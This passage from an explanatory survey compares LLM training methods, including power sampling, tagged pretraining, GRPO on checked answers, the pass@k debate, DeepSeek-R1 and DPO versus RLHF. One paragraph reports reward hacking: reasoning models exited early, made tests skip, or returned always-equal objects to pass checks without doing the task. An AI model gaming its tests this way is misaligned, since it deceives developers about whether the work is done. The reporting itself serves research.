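Without any training, power sampling came close to GRPO on math and beat it on the other two tests. But GRPO was sometimes a weak baseline outside math. For example, it lowered the programming score of another model, Phi-3.5-mini, from 21.3% to 13.4%. The comparison also provides little evidence about RLHF. The last column shows how often an AI judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, and even with the best method, it preferred Qwen2.5-7B's less than 10% of the time.

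Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that these samplers don't reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of compute and work mainly by searching for probable text. A simpler search did almost as well. It generated 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and copied them. This scored 70.0% on MATH500 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.6% for a recent power sampler. The tuned version of the model scored 73.1% with ordinary sampling. When Talwar and colleagues trained the base model to match the power distribution more closely, its answers became far too short, because shorter texts tend to be more probable.

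In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) made power sampling up to 12.6 times faster, with similar accuracy, by focusing the rewriting on points where the model is uncertain.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that the power distribution is also the best policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty when the reward is the model's own log-probability for the answer. Setting r to β(α − 1) ln π_ref in the earlier formula gives π_ref^α after normalization. Power sampling therefore works only if more probable answers tend to be better.

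This may often be true of math solutions, but not of the three summaries in the first section. Their probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the least probable, C, was the best. With α at 2, power sampling changes the probabilities to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, which makes the worst summary more common and almost eliminates the best one.

### Tagging text by quality during pretraining

A predictor can learn which text is good if its training data contains that information. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested several ways of adding it. The most successful was conditional training, which has four steps:

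1. A program splits each document into sentences, or lines of code, and scores each one.
2. It puts a "good" tag before every segment that scores at or above a threshold and a "bad" tag before the rest.
3. The model trains on the tagged text by ordinary next-token prediction.
4. To get good text, the user starts the prompt with the "good" tag.

Conditioning addresses the complaint that a perfect predictor would reproduce the bad summaries in its data. The model still learns facts and language from bad text, but it also learns to tell bad text from good.

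A threshold of 1, applied to whole summaries, would tag A "bad" and B and C "good". A perfect predictor given the "good" tag would write B 75% of the time and C 25%, their original ratio of three to one. This would raise the average reward from 0.5 to 1.25, at a divergence of 0.92 nats from the original model. The best policy under a KL penalty could average about 1.51 at the same divergence, because it also uses the difference in reward between B and C, which two tags discard. More tags would recover some of that information.

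Conditional training and RLHF with a KL penalty are closely related in theory. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) treats alignment as Bayesian inference, with the pretrained model as the prior over text and human preferences as the evidence that updates it. Conditional training applies the update through tags, and RLHF with a KL penalty applies it through the factor e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty.

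Korbak and colleagues trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. They had three aims: less toxic text, less personal information, and Python code that follows the PEP 8 style guide. They compared ordinary pretraining with five alternatives:

- *Conditional training* used the tags described above.
- *Filtering* dropped low-scoring documents and repeated the others to keep the amount of training the same.
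- *Unlikelihood training* lowered the probability of the tokens in bad segments.
- *Reward-weighted regression* multiplied each segment's loss by a factor that grew exponentially with its score.
- *Advantage-weighted regression* did the same after subtracting an estimate of the expected score.

Conditional training gave the best overall balance between avoiding unwanted text and preserving ability. It cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and slightly beat ordinary pretraining on the LAMBADA last-word test. Filtering did better on code style, but it reduced general ability more than any other method in both the code and personal information tasks. The two regression methods improved the scores only slightly.

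On programming problems, conditional training did worse than ordinary pretraining, and some of the other methods matched or beat it. Conditional training also made the models' text somewhat less varied.

The researchers then tested whether feedback could wait until after ordinary pretraining. The model trained with tags from the start produced 0.0013 detected items of personal information per character, or about one every 770 characters. Using tags only for the second half of training gave 0.0018, and using them only for the last tenth gave 0.0023. Early feedback also made the model more resistant to prompts designed to draw out personal information, which InstructGPT wrote and improved over ten rounds. The model tagged from the start scored as badly after ten rounds as a fine-tuned model did after one, though its scores were still getting worse at the end.

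These results show that learning bad habits and then unlearning them is inefficient, but they don't show that conditional training beats RLHF. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because it did worse than their supervised methods, so the paper has no comparison with a well-tuned version of it. The same programs scored both the training text and the results, and the personal-information detector counted any mention of a person, place or organization as personal information. A program can find an insult or a badly formatted line in a small piece of text, but it can't tell from a single sentence whether a summary has left out the main point.

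Google used a version of the method in a much larger model, PaLM 2, tagging only a fraction of the pretraining data. According to Korbak and colleagues, this worked well for toxicity. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a variation that inserts a warning tag at random points within unsafe passages. When the model writes, a search procedure avoids continuations likely to lead to the tag.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) goes further by bringing an AI judge into pretraining. It argues against simply filtering out unsafe text, on the grounds that a model that has never seen any can't handle it when a user supplies it. Some of the experiments use DPO on the model's own outputs during pretraining, so the method includes much of what proponents of the prediction view hoped to avoid.

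### Changing the prediction target

Developers can also keep the text as it is and change how much each prediction counts. Reward-weighted regression weights predictions by a quality score. Helm and colleagues instead give more weight to tokens on which a long-context model and a short-context model disagree.

They illustrate this with a passage from *One Hundred Years of Solitude* in which the character Melquíades returns after an absence of about 10,000 tokens. The loss on "Mel", the first piece of the name, was 3.76 for the model that could see the earlier mention and 4.84 for the one that couldn't. The token's score is the difference, 1.08. Both models predicted the ending "ades" easily, so it scored only about 0.01.

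When Llama 3 8B was trained to handle longer texts, one version of the weighting raised its score on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, from 44.4 to 46.5, but lowered its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 63.4 to 60.2. A milder version reached 45.1 on LongBench with no loss on MMLU. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights would be best with unlimited data, so the weighting is a way to get more from limited data.

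The GPT-3 paper cited an earlier attempt by Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer to choose what a model predicts. Their model learned by filling in gaps in text, and some of its training hid names and dates instead of random words. This improved its answers to factual questions. In the chess report from the second section, hiding names and dates would direct training toward the winner's name and away from style. It wouldn't help much with tasks where the important words are not names or dates.

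In *Learning What to Predict*, Ke and Fanti (2026) let a second, smaller network, called the task designer, choose the targets. Ordinary training sets a target probability of 100% for the next token. The task designer might instead set it at 90% and divide the rest among other tokens to which the model assigns high probability.

The method judges a target by comparing the gradient for the proposed prediction task with the gradient for problems the developer cares about. A gradient lists how a loss changes with each parameter. Suppose a model has two parameters and the gradient on those problems is (2, −1). A target with gradient (1, 0) has a value of 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 2, and a target with gradient (0, 1) has a value of −1. With a step of 0.01, training on the first would lower the loss on the problems by about 0.02, and training on the second would raise it by about 0.01. The designer learns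 to propose targets with high values, and the main model never trains directly on the problems.

The method used 1,024 grade-school math problems as feedback and, with equal training time, raised Qwen1.5-4B's accuracy on similar problems from 56.5% to 59.0%. Random feedback lowered it to 54.3%, so the choice of problems mattered. The gain was smaller for a larger model. After the researchers removed text that closely resembled the test problems, the gain shrank to 0.8 points, less than the typical variation between runs. In a separate comparison, supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO gave the highest accuracy but required more resources.

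### Whether preferences need reinforcement learning

In 2020, readers of Stiennon and colleagues' summarization paper asked why learning from human preferences should need reinforcement learning if next-token training already produces text that people like. The question applies to all of this work. If a model writes that Paris is the capital of Canada, a labeler could mark the word "Canada", and training could make that word less likely at that point. It seems roundabout to have the labeler judge the whole text instead and then use reinforcement learning to work out which word was wrong.

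One reply is that many faults aren't in any particular word. When a summary leaves out an important fact, as the supervised model's summary of the beach post did, a labeler has no wrong token to mark. Another reply is that labelers can mark only a small sample of text. Applying their marks to new text requires a network that predicts them, which is a reward model that scores one token at a time. In Korbak and colleagues' experiments, unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of bad tokens, worked well for toxicity but made little difference for personal information or code style.

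These are good reasons to collect judgments of whole outputs, but not necessarily to use reinforcement learning. Developers could have people pick the best of several outputs and train the model to imitate the ones they pick, or train it directly on the comparisons with DPO.

Human judgments are harder to do without. Conditional training needs someone to decide what counts as toxic and where to set the threshold. Ke and Fanti's designer needs problems that someone has chosen and solved, and token weighting starts from a decision that distant context matters. Even a plain collection of text or images reflects people's choices. Lao (2026) makes this argument about computer vision in *Position*, where models trained without labels still learn from photographers' choices, such as putting the tiger in the center of the picture. Power sampling adds no further judgment, so it has no way to favor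 summary C.

The dispute is therefore mostly about when to bring in human judgment, which affects how much of it people can supply. 3.3 billion tokens are too many for people to tag, so a program has to do it, and the tags can reflect only judgments that a program can make. A developer who later changes the standard must also retag the text and retrain the model. Stiennon and colleagues needed only about 65,000 comparisons, few enough for people to make after reading each post.

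## The view that reward should come from checked outcomes

Conditioning, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF all base their standard of a good output on what people wrote or approved of. Some researchers think both are the wrong source. People's writing contains mistakes, and people sometimes approve of the wrong thing, as labelers may have done when they preferred copied sentences in OpenAI's first summarizing experiments. These researchers think the reward should depend on whether the output works, for example whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct.

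### Sutton's case against imitation

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, gave an uncompromising version of the argument in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a language model learns from records of a situation and what a person did in it, which implicitly teach it to do the same. The people who wrote the text had a model of the world. A system that mimics them can predict what a person would say, but Sutton denied that it can predict what will happen.

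Sutton also said that language models have no goal and therefore, in his view, aren't intelligent. Patel answered that their goal is to predict the next token. Sutton didn't accept this as a goal, because a system that only predicts the tokens it receives has no influence on them.

Sutton's other main complaint was that language models have no ground truth to learn from. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that gets reward, so a system can test any belief about what to do. A model trained on text has no such test in ordinary use, because nothing defines the right thing to say. Patel suggested that imitation gives a model a good prior, a starting point that lets it get some answers right and so begin to learn from experience. Sutton replied that a prior has to be an initial belief about some truth, and that this setup has no such truth.

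Human feedback would define the right thing to say, but Sutton's alternative doesn't depend on people's opinions: "You try things, you see what works. No one has to tell you."

Patel then pointed out that models trained by reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and asked why the method couldn't extend to other subjects. Sutton agreed that a model looking for a proof can have a goal. But he thought mathematics was a special case, closer to planning, because its consequences can be computed, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. So he accepts, in mathematics, the kind of reward used by companies that train language models on checked answers, but he rejects starting from a language model.

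He rejects it mainly on historical grounds. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that AI methods built on human knowledge do well for a while and then lose to methods that rely on computation and learning. AlphaZero fits this pattern, since it learned board games without human examples and improved on AlphaGo. Sutton told Patel that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be a mistake, but that in practice it always has been, perhaps because researchers become attached to it. Sutton is predicting which approach will win in the end. The experiments below support Patel on the narrower question of whether imitation is a useful starting point today.

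### From a checked answer to an update

A verifiable reward is one that a program computes by checking the outcome. Here is a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. In a town of 900 residents, 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs, 562 own a garden spade, and everyone owns a bag of candy hearts. If 437 own exactly two of these things and 234 own exactly three, how many own all four?

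The residents own 2,024 things, which is 1,124 more than one each. Those with two things account for 437 of the extras and those with three account for 468. That leaves 219 extras for the people with all four, who have three extras each, so there are 73 of them.

With GRPO, the algorithm that compares each answer with others in its group, training on this problem goes as follows:

1. The policy writes eight solutions, each ending with a final answer in a set format.
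2. A program compares each final answer with 73. Suppose two match. They get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0.
3. The program computes the group's average reward, 0.25, and its standard deviation, 0.43.
4. It subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, is +1.73 for the two correct solutions and −0.58 for the six wrong ones.
5. Training makes every token of the correct solutions more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

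The algorithm then moves on to other problems. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the size of the update depend on how rare success was.

| Correct solutions out of 8 | Advantage of a correct one | Advantage of a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If only one of the eight solutions is correct, training strongly reinforces it. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every solution scores the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

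Checking outcomes requires people to supply problems and their answers, but not to write solutions or compare them. It also doesn't require training a reward model. Because the check covers only the final answer, the policy can learn any method of reaching it.

### DeepSeek-R1

In *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used this approach to train a large base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on mathematics, programming and logic problems without any supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suspected that human-written solutions would limit the model, partly because people often leave out the steps where they check their work or change their minds. The reward gave equal weight to getting a correct result and to putting the reasoning between the right tags. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each.

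The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on the 2024 AIME. Taking the most common of several answers raised this to 86.7%. Its solutions grew much longer during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, although training rewarded neither length nor reconsideration. At $2 per processor-hour, the run cost about $202,000, excluding the base model's pretraining.

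*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the base model's pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and that this let the model generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages in that data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. This makes the case a poor example of learning without imitation, though it is still a good example of learning without human demonstrations of the task.

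R1-Zero's output was also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make a product, DeepSeek started again from the base model with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples. The last stage added reward models for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers compared by another DeepSeek model.

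| | R1-Zero | R1 before the last stage | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

Reward from checked answers had produced nearly all of the mathematical ability but did little for the qualities people want in ordinary conversation, which came from the kinds of training Sutton objects to.

Newer models have surpassed these scores, and by late 2026 this kind of training is routine for large models such as Step 3.5 Flash. It also helps small models. In *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 7,500 mathematics problems, and the model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 23% to 46%.

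### New ability or more reliable old ability

R1-Zero's base model could already solve some AIME problems, so R1-Zero may have improved because training taught it to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or because it now often solves problems it used to solve only rarely.

Researchers try to separate these with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then:

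pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts. Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first in 30% of its attempts and the second in 2%. Training raises the first rate to 95% but lowers the second to zero.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
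|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 48% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is three times as accurate on a single attempt, yet it can no longer solve one of the two problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

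| | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy on the test problems almost tripled, but the model could solve about 43 fewer of them in 256 attempts. The tradeoff was especially poor in the last 150 steps, which raised pass@1 by 1.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 2.7.

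Yue and colleagues also looked at which problems each model could solve. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, another version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once before training and 19 afterward, and all 19 were among the original 23. On a set of about 50 programming problems, the number fell from 23 to 20, with one problem gained and four lost. A model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions did better than its base model at every number of attempts. They concluded that reinforcement learning of this kind draws on reasoning the base model already has, while copying a stronger model can add new reasoning.

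Lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success. The researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 out of 25 problems. Code tests are also hard to pass by guessing.

The results are less uniform than the conclusion, though. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, models trained with three of them matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the test problems. The losses in the table also stay small until training has gone on for some time. Part of the evidence that trained models use only reasoning already present in the base model is the fairly high probability that the base model assigned to solutions to just two AIME problems.

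#### Why rare successes disappear

In theory, training shouldn't lower pass@k. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). With β at 0.25, a model that solved a problem 2% of the time before training would solve it 53% of the time afterward. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, therefore looks for the cause of the fall in the small number of samples used in training. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight samples contains no correct solution 92% of the time. If it solves the problem 0.2% of the time, that figure rises to 98%.

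Those groups provide no signal to preserve the rare right answer, though they don't reward wrong ones either. Updates from easier problems change the same parameters and make the model's answers less varied, so the rare solution may disappear before training ever samples it. Zhou tested a simple remedy that trained the policy as usual on problems the base model solved at least once in eight attempts. On the other problems, training only held the policy close to the base model. This improved both pass@1 and pass@256 compared with ordinary GRPO.

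Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute diversity collapse to training for too long on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem one time in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already practically 100%, so more training can't raise it but can still narrow the model's range of solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over one set of problems. Between the 5th pass and the 20th, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

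If the metric falls for this reason, the model may still have learned something new. Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, although a larger number of solvable problems became unsolvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. GRPO gets no training signal from such problems because it compares each answer with the others in its group. Chen and colleagues instead scored each wrong answer as −1, so eight wrong answers can still push the model toward trying something else.

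Their argument goes too far in treating any problem with one success in eight attempts as safely solved. A model with a 0.5% success rate on a problem will succeed at least once in about 4% of groups of eight attempts, but its pass@256 is only 72%, so more training on that problem could help.

Tan and colleagues also got good results from wrong answers. They first trained a model only to make its wrong solutions less likely, leaving the question out of the update, and then switched to GRPO. This gave higher pass@k than GRPO alone and brought Qwen3-4B to 51% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcing correct solutions without the question made the model worse.

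#### Evidence of new ability

*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a cleaner case of improvement, in a model that navigates pictures of mazes. The base model almost never succeeded once a path had more than two steps or one turn, and on mazes with at least five steps and two turns it failed even with 512 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model could handle paths of about six steps and solved about 10% of mazes with two turns. The base model might have solved the harder mazes on very rare occasions, given more attempts. But it is hard to explain the improvement as training only making familiar successes more frequent, and skills learned on easier mazes presumably carried over.

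Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested whether the order of training stages matters. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved along the way. For the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 also rose substantially. When they used supervised fine-tuning first, as developers usually do, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that a model that has already seen solutions to the training questions refines those solutions, while one that hasn't must find its own.

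This gives some support to the view that rewards can teach something new, but it doesn't refute Yue and colleagues. Their mathematics experiments also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, without supervised fine-tuning first, and pass@256 still fell. The results may differ because a fully trained commercial base model has already been trained on many worked solutions. They may also differ because Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts. The base model overtakes the trained one at seven attempts in the two-problem example, but it can take many more in real tests.

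Their gains also had limits. Some runs on the earliest copies failed to improve, and the headline figures exclude them. Reinforcement learning alone did less well on competition problems until they added 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to pretraining, which helped more than making the model four times as large. And when supervised fine-tuning used about 23 different solutions to each problem instead of one, it beat reinforcement learning on pass@8 and pass@32. The varied examples gave the model a wider range than its own exploration did, which weakens the case that imitation is the wrong place to start.

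*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two sides. It argues that training first narrows the model by reinforcing tokens that are already likely, then, if continued long enough, turns to promising but unlikely tokens and expands what the model can do. The longer runs described here suggest otherwise so far, since pass@256 kept falling in both Yue's and Chen's experiments. But both trained repeatedly on a fixed set of problems, and a larger or changing set might give a different result.

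On long tasks, it is also hard to separate gaining a new ability from becoming more reliable. If a task has ten steps and a base model gets each one right 30% of the time, it will complete the whole task about once in 170,000 attempts, and its pass@256 is close to zero. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will complete the task about 60% of the time. It has gained a practical ability to do the task without learning any new step. This is probably why training that looks like mere sharpening on short mathematics problems can still matter so much for agents that work for hours. The open experiments in this dispute used models of at most 32 billion parameters and mostly short problems, so they provide little evidence about the largest models.

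The dispute also matters more to someone who can check many answers than to someone who gets only one. A programmer with a good set of tests can run 256 attempts and keep the one that passes, so if the model loses coverage, the programmer solves fewer problems. A person asking a medical question can't tell which of 256 answers is right and will prefer the model with the higher pass@1.

### Rewarding predictions during pretraining

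Checked answers are scarce compared with ordinary text. Reinforcement pre-training addresses this by checking the model's predictions against the text itself, so any document can supply checkable problems. The model reads a passage up to some point, reasons about what comes next, and earns a reward if its guess matches the real next token.

Reasoning could help a model predict some tokens. If a chess report lists all the moves and then names the winner, a model that works out the final position can predict the name, while one that relies on the report's style has to guess. But models that haven't been trained to reason before predicting tokens don't necessarily benefit from it. In *LoopRPT*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B write out its reasoning before predicting tokens in mathematical text, and its accuracy on the easiest group of tokens fell from 47% to 11%.

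Tang and colleagues' method uses models that repeat an internal computation up to four times before each prediction, in place of written reasoning. It rewards each repetition according to how much more probability the model gives the true token than a slowly changing copy of the model does, and it penalizes extra repetitions. The gain is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so if the copy gives the true token a probability of 0.2 and the model gives it 0.4, the gain is ln 2, or 0.69. They trained on hard tokens from a few thousand competition problems and their solutions. For a model with 2.6 billion parameters, accuracy on hard tokens rose from 34.5% to 38.1% with all four repetitions, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 81.8% to 85.4%.

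In *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction*, Hwang, Wu and colleagues (2026) reward a model for predicting several tokens at once. The model continues a text from a point where it is uncertain, and the reward depends on how closely its internal representation of that continuation resembles its representation of the real one. A model that writes "cars are fast" where the text has "automobiles move quickly" can therefore get credit, although next-token training would penalize it heavily. In models that compress what they have read into a fixed-size memory, the method improved question answering over long documents more than further next-token training did.

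One objection is that this is still prediction. Both papers describe their rewards as self-supervised, and the standard for a good output is still whatever someone wrote, including misleading summaries. Sutton's complaint also applies, because the model's guess doesn't affect the text that follows.

A reward for matching the text can even be worse than the next-token loss in one respect. It is highest when the model always guesses the most likely token, so training on it alone would make the model overconfident, like the earlier policy that always answered 1912. Hwang and colleagues keep the next-token loss alongside their reward, though they say this is to prevent forgetting.

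These methods do change how the model arrives at a prediction. The text provides the answer but not the reasoning or internal computation behind it, so the model has to develop that by trial and error. This addresses part of the case against imitation, but not Brown and colleagues' complaint that prediction is the wrong goal for a useful assistant.

### What a check can miss

Many tasks, such as writing, which *DeepSeek-R1* gives as an example, have no reliable check. Where DeepSeek had no dependable signal, it used examples annotated by people and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps, because a policy trained for longer against a reward model tends to exploit the reward model's flaws. Rubrics and AI judges extend reinforcement learning to such tasks by reintroducing judgment. Even a good check may be too slow. DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software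 engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate, and R1 was only modestly better at it than the company's earlier model.

Checking outcomes can also reward bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues present one of the base model's solutions to the candy hearts problem as an example of correct reasoning. The solution gives the total number of possessions as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel out, so the final answer, 73, is correct. GRPO would reinforce every token of that solution, including both errors. This should matter less over many problems, because bad arithmetic usually leads to a wrong answer, but that doesn't protect a user who relies on the reasoning.

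Models also learn to pass the check without doing the task. In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI described a reasoning model that did this while training on programming problems. It made the program exit before all the tests had run, or raised an error that caused the testing software to skip them. Either trick could earn the reward for correct code. Later that year, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about tricks of this kind and trained it on some of the company's real programming tasks. The model learned to use them, for instance by returning an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with. A verifiable reward is thus only as reliable as the program that computes it. A faulty test is easier to repair than a reward model, but developers can repair it only if they notice the fault.

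Writing the tests takes judgment too. DeepSeek collected more than 7,000 programming problems from two competition sites that don't publish their tests. It had a language model write programs to generate tests, then discarded those that correct human submissions failed and, from the rest, kept those that incorrect submissions failed. Whether code counted as correct therefore depended on which mistakes earlier programmers had happened to make.

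People also decide which outcomes deserve a reward. To stop R1 from switching languages in the middle of its reasoning, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this slightly lowered performance on programming problems, but the company kept the reward because people prefer reasoning they can read. Checking the answers could not have settled whether readability was worth the lower performance. When Patel asked Sutton what the reward should be for a general learning system, Sutton also left the choice open, saying that the reward function is arbitrary. For a chess player it is winning, and for a squirrel it might be getting nuts.

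## Whether a separate reward model adds anything to training directly on preferences

When no program can check an output, training still depends on people's judgments. RLHF uses those judgments to train a reward model, which is then used to train the policy. Developers could instead fit the policy directly to people's comparisons of outputs, which is simpler and takes less compute. Yet in most studies comparing the two methods, using a reward model has produced better policies. This is surprising because the reward model learns about people's preferences only from those same judgments, and passing data through a model can lose information but can't create any.

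### Fitting the policy directly

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the best-known direct method, DPO, from the same objective as RLHF. They started from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(r/β) and divides by a normalizing term, Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

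r(x, y) = β ln [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for every output to a given prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on reward gaps. Putting the current policy π in place of π* gives the DPO loss:

loss = −ln σ(β ln [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β ln [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

We can check this with the three summaries from the first section. With β at 1, the best policy raised C's probability from 0.10 to 0.34 and lowered A's from 0.60 to 0.28. The expression inside σ is then ln(0.34/0.10) − ln(0.28/0.60) = 1.22 + 0.76 = 1.98, which equals the true reward gap of 2 up to rounding.

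Any language model defines an implicit reward, β ln(π/π_ref), and DPO fits that reward to human preference comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this implicit reward can express any preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model can.

Each training step makes the chosen output more likely and the rejected one less likely. The step is weighted by how wrong the implicit reward is. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so every comparison has a weight of 0.5. If the implicit reward later favors the chosen output by 2, the weight falls to 0.12, and if it favors the rejected output by 2, the weight rises to 0.88. Without this weighting, training could make the model's text degenerate.

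DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and the policy doesn't have to generate any text during training. In the original tests, it also seemed to work better than PPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. When people compared the two directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. DPO also did better on news articles, which neither policy had trained on, winning 36% of comparisons to PPO's 26%.

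Later studies mostly found the opposite. They usually distinguish offline training, which uses a fixed set of outputs, from online training, in which the policy keeps writing new outputs and a separate scorer rates them. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) report a consensus in recent work that online methods can perform better, though they take more computation and are less stable.

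### Why both routes should give the same policy

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that under ideal conditions the detour through a reward model makes no difference. The simplest version of the theorem leaves out the reference model, and rewards the policy for keeping its outputs varied instead of penalizing its distance from the reference. The argument has two steps:

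1. Suppose the possible reward models are exactly the functions ln π(y | x) for the possible policies π. Fitting a reward model and fitting a policy then means minimizing the same loss over the same functions. If π̂ is the policy that fits the comparisons best, the best reward model is ln π̂.
2. The best policy for a reward r gives each output a probability proportional to e^r. For the reward ln π̂, this is π̂ itself, so reinforcement learning arrives at the policy that direct training had already found.

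The theorem requires the two families of models to match in this way and each optimization to find its exact optimum. A second version adds the reference model and proves that RLHF and DPO agree. This version also requires the family of policies to include the one that minimizes DPO's loss among all possible policies. Neither version depends on how many comparisons there are or which outputs they cover.

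In practice, the reward model and the policy come fairly close to meeting the condition about matching families, because they usually have the same architecture except for the last layer, and developers often start both from the same checkpoint.

### A controlled comparison

To see whether the theorem holds in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained models from Pythia, a family of open language models, to summarize Reddit posts. They began with a supervised model and about 93,000 prompts with human comparisons. For the offline route, they trained the policy on the comparisons with DPO. For the online route, they did the following:

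1. They added one layer to the same supervised model and trained it on the same comparisons as a reward model.
2. They sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy.
3. The reward model ranked the 25, and the top and bottom summaries became a new comparison.
4. They trained the policy on the new comparisons with the DPO loss and the same settings as before.

Using DPO's loss for both routes means that a difference between DPO and PPO can't explain the result. Only the training data differed. GPT-4o then compared each policy's summaries of 600 posts with human-written ones. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates, averaged over three runs:

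| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The online route did about 6 points better when both began with the supervised model and took the same number of training steps. The last row is perhaps more surprising, because a reward model trained on the comparisons DPO had already used still improved the DPO policy by 4 to 10 points, without any new human judgments. The improvement also appeared in a measure that combined the policy's fit to the human comparisons with its distance from the reference model and didn't involve GPT-4o.

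### Explanations that don't account for the gap

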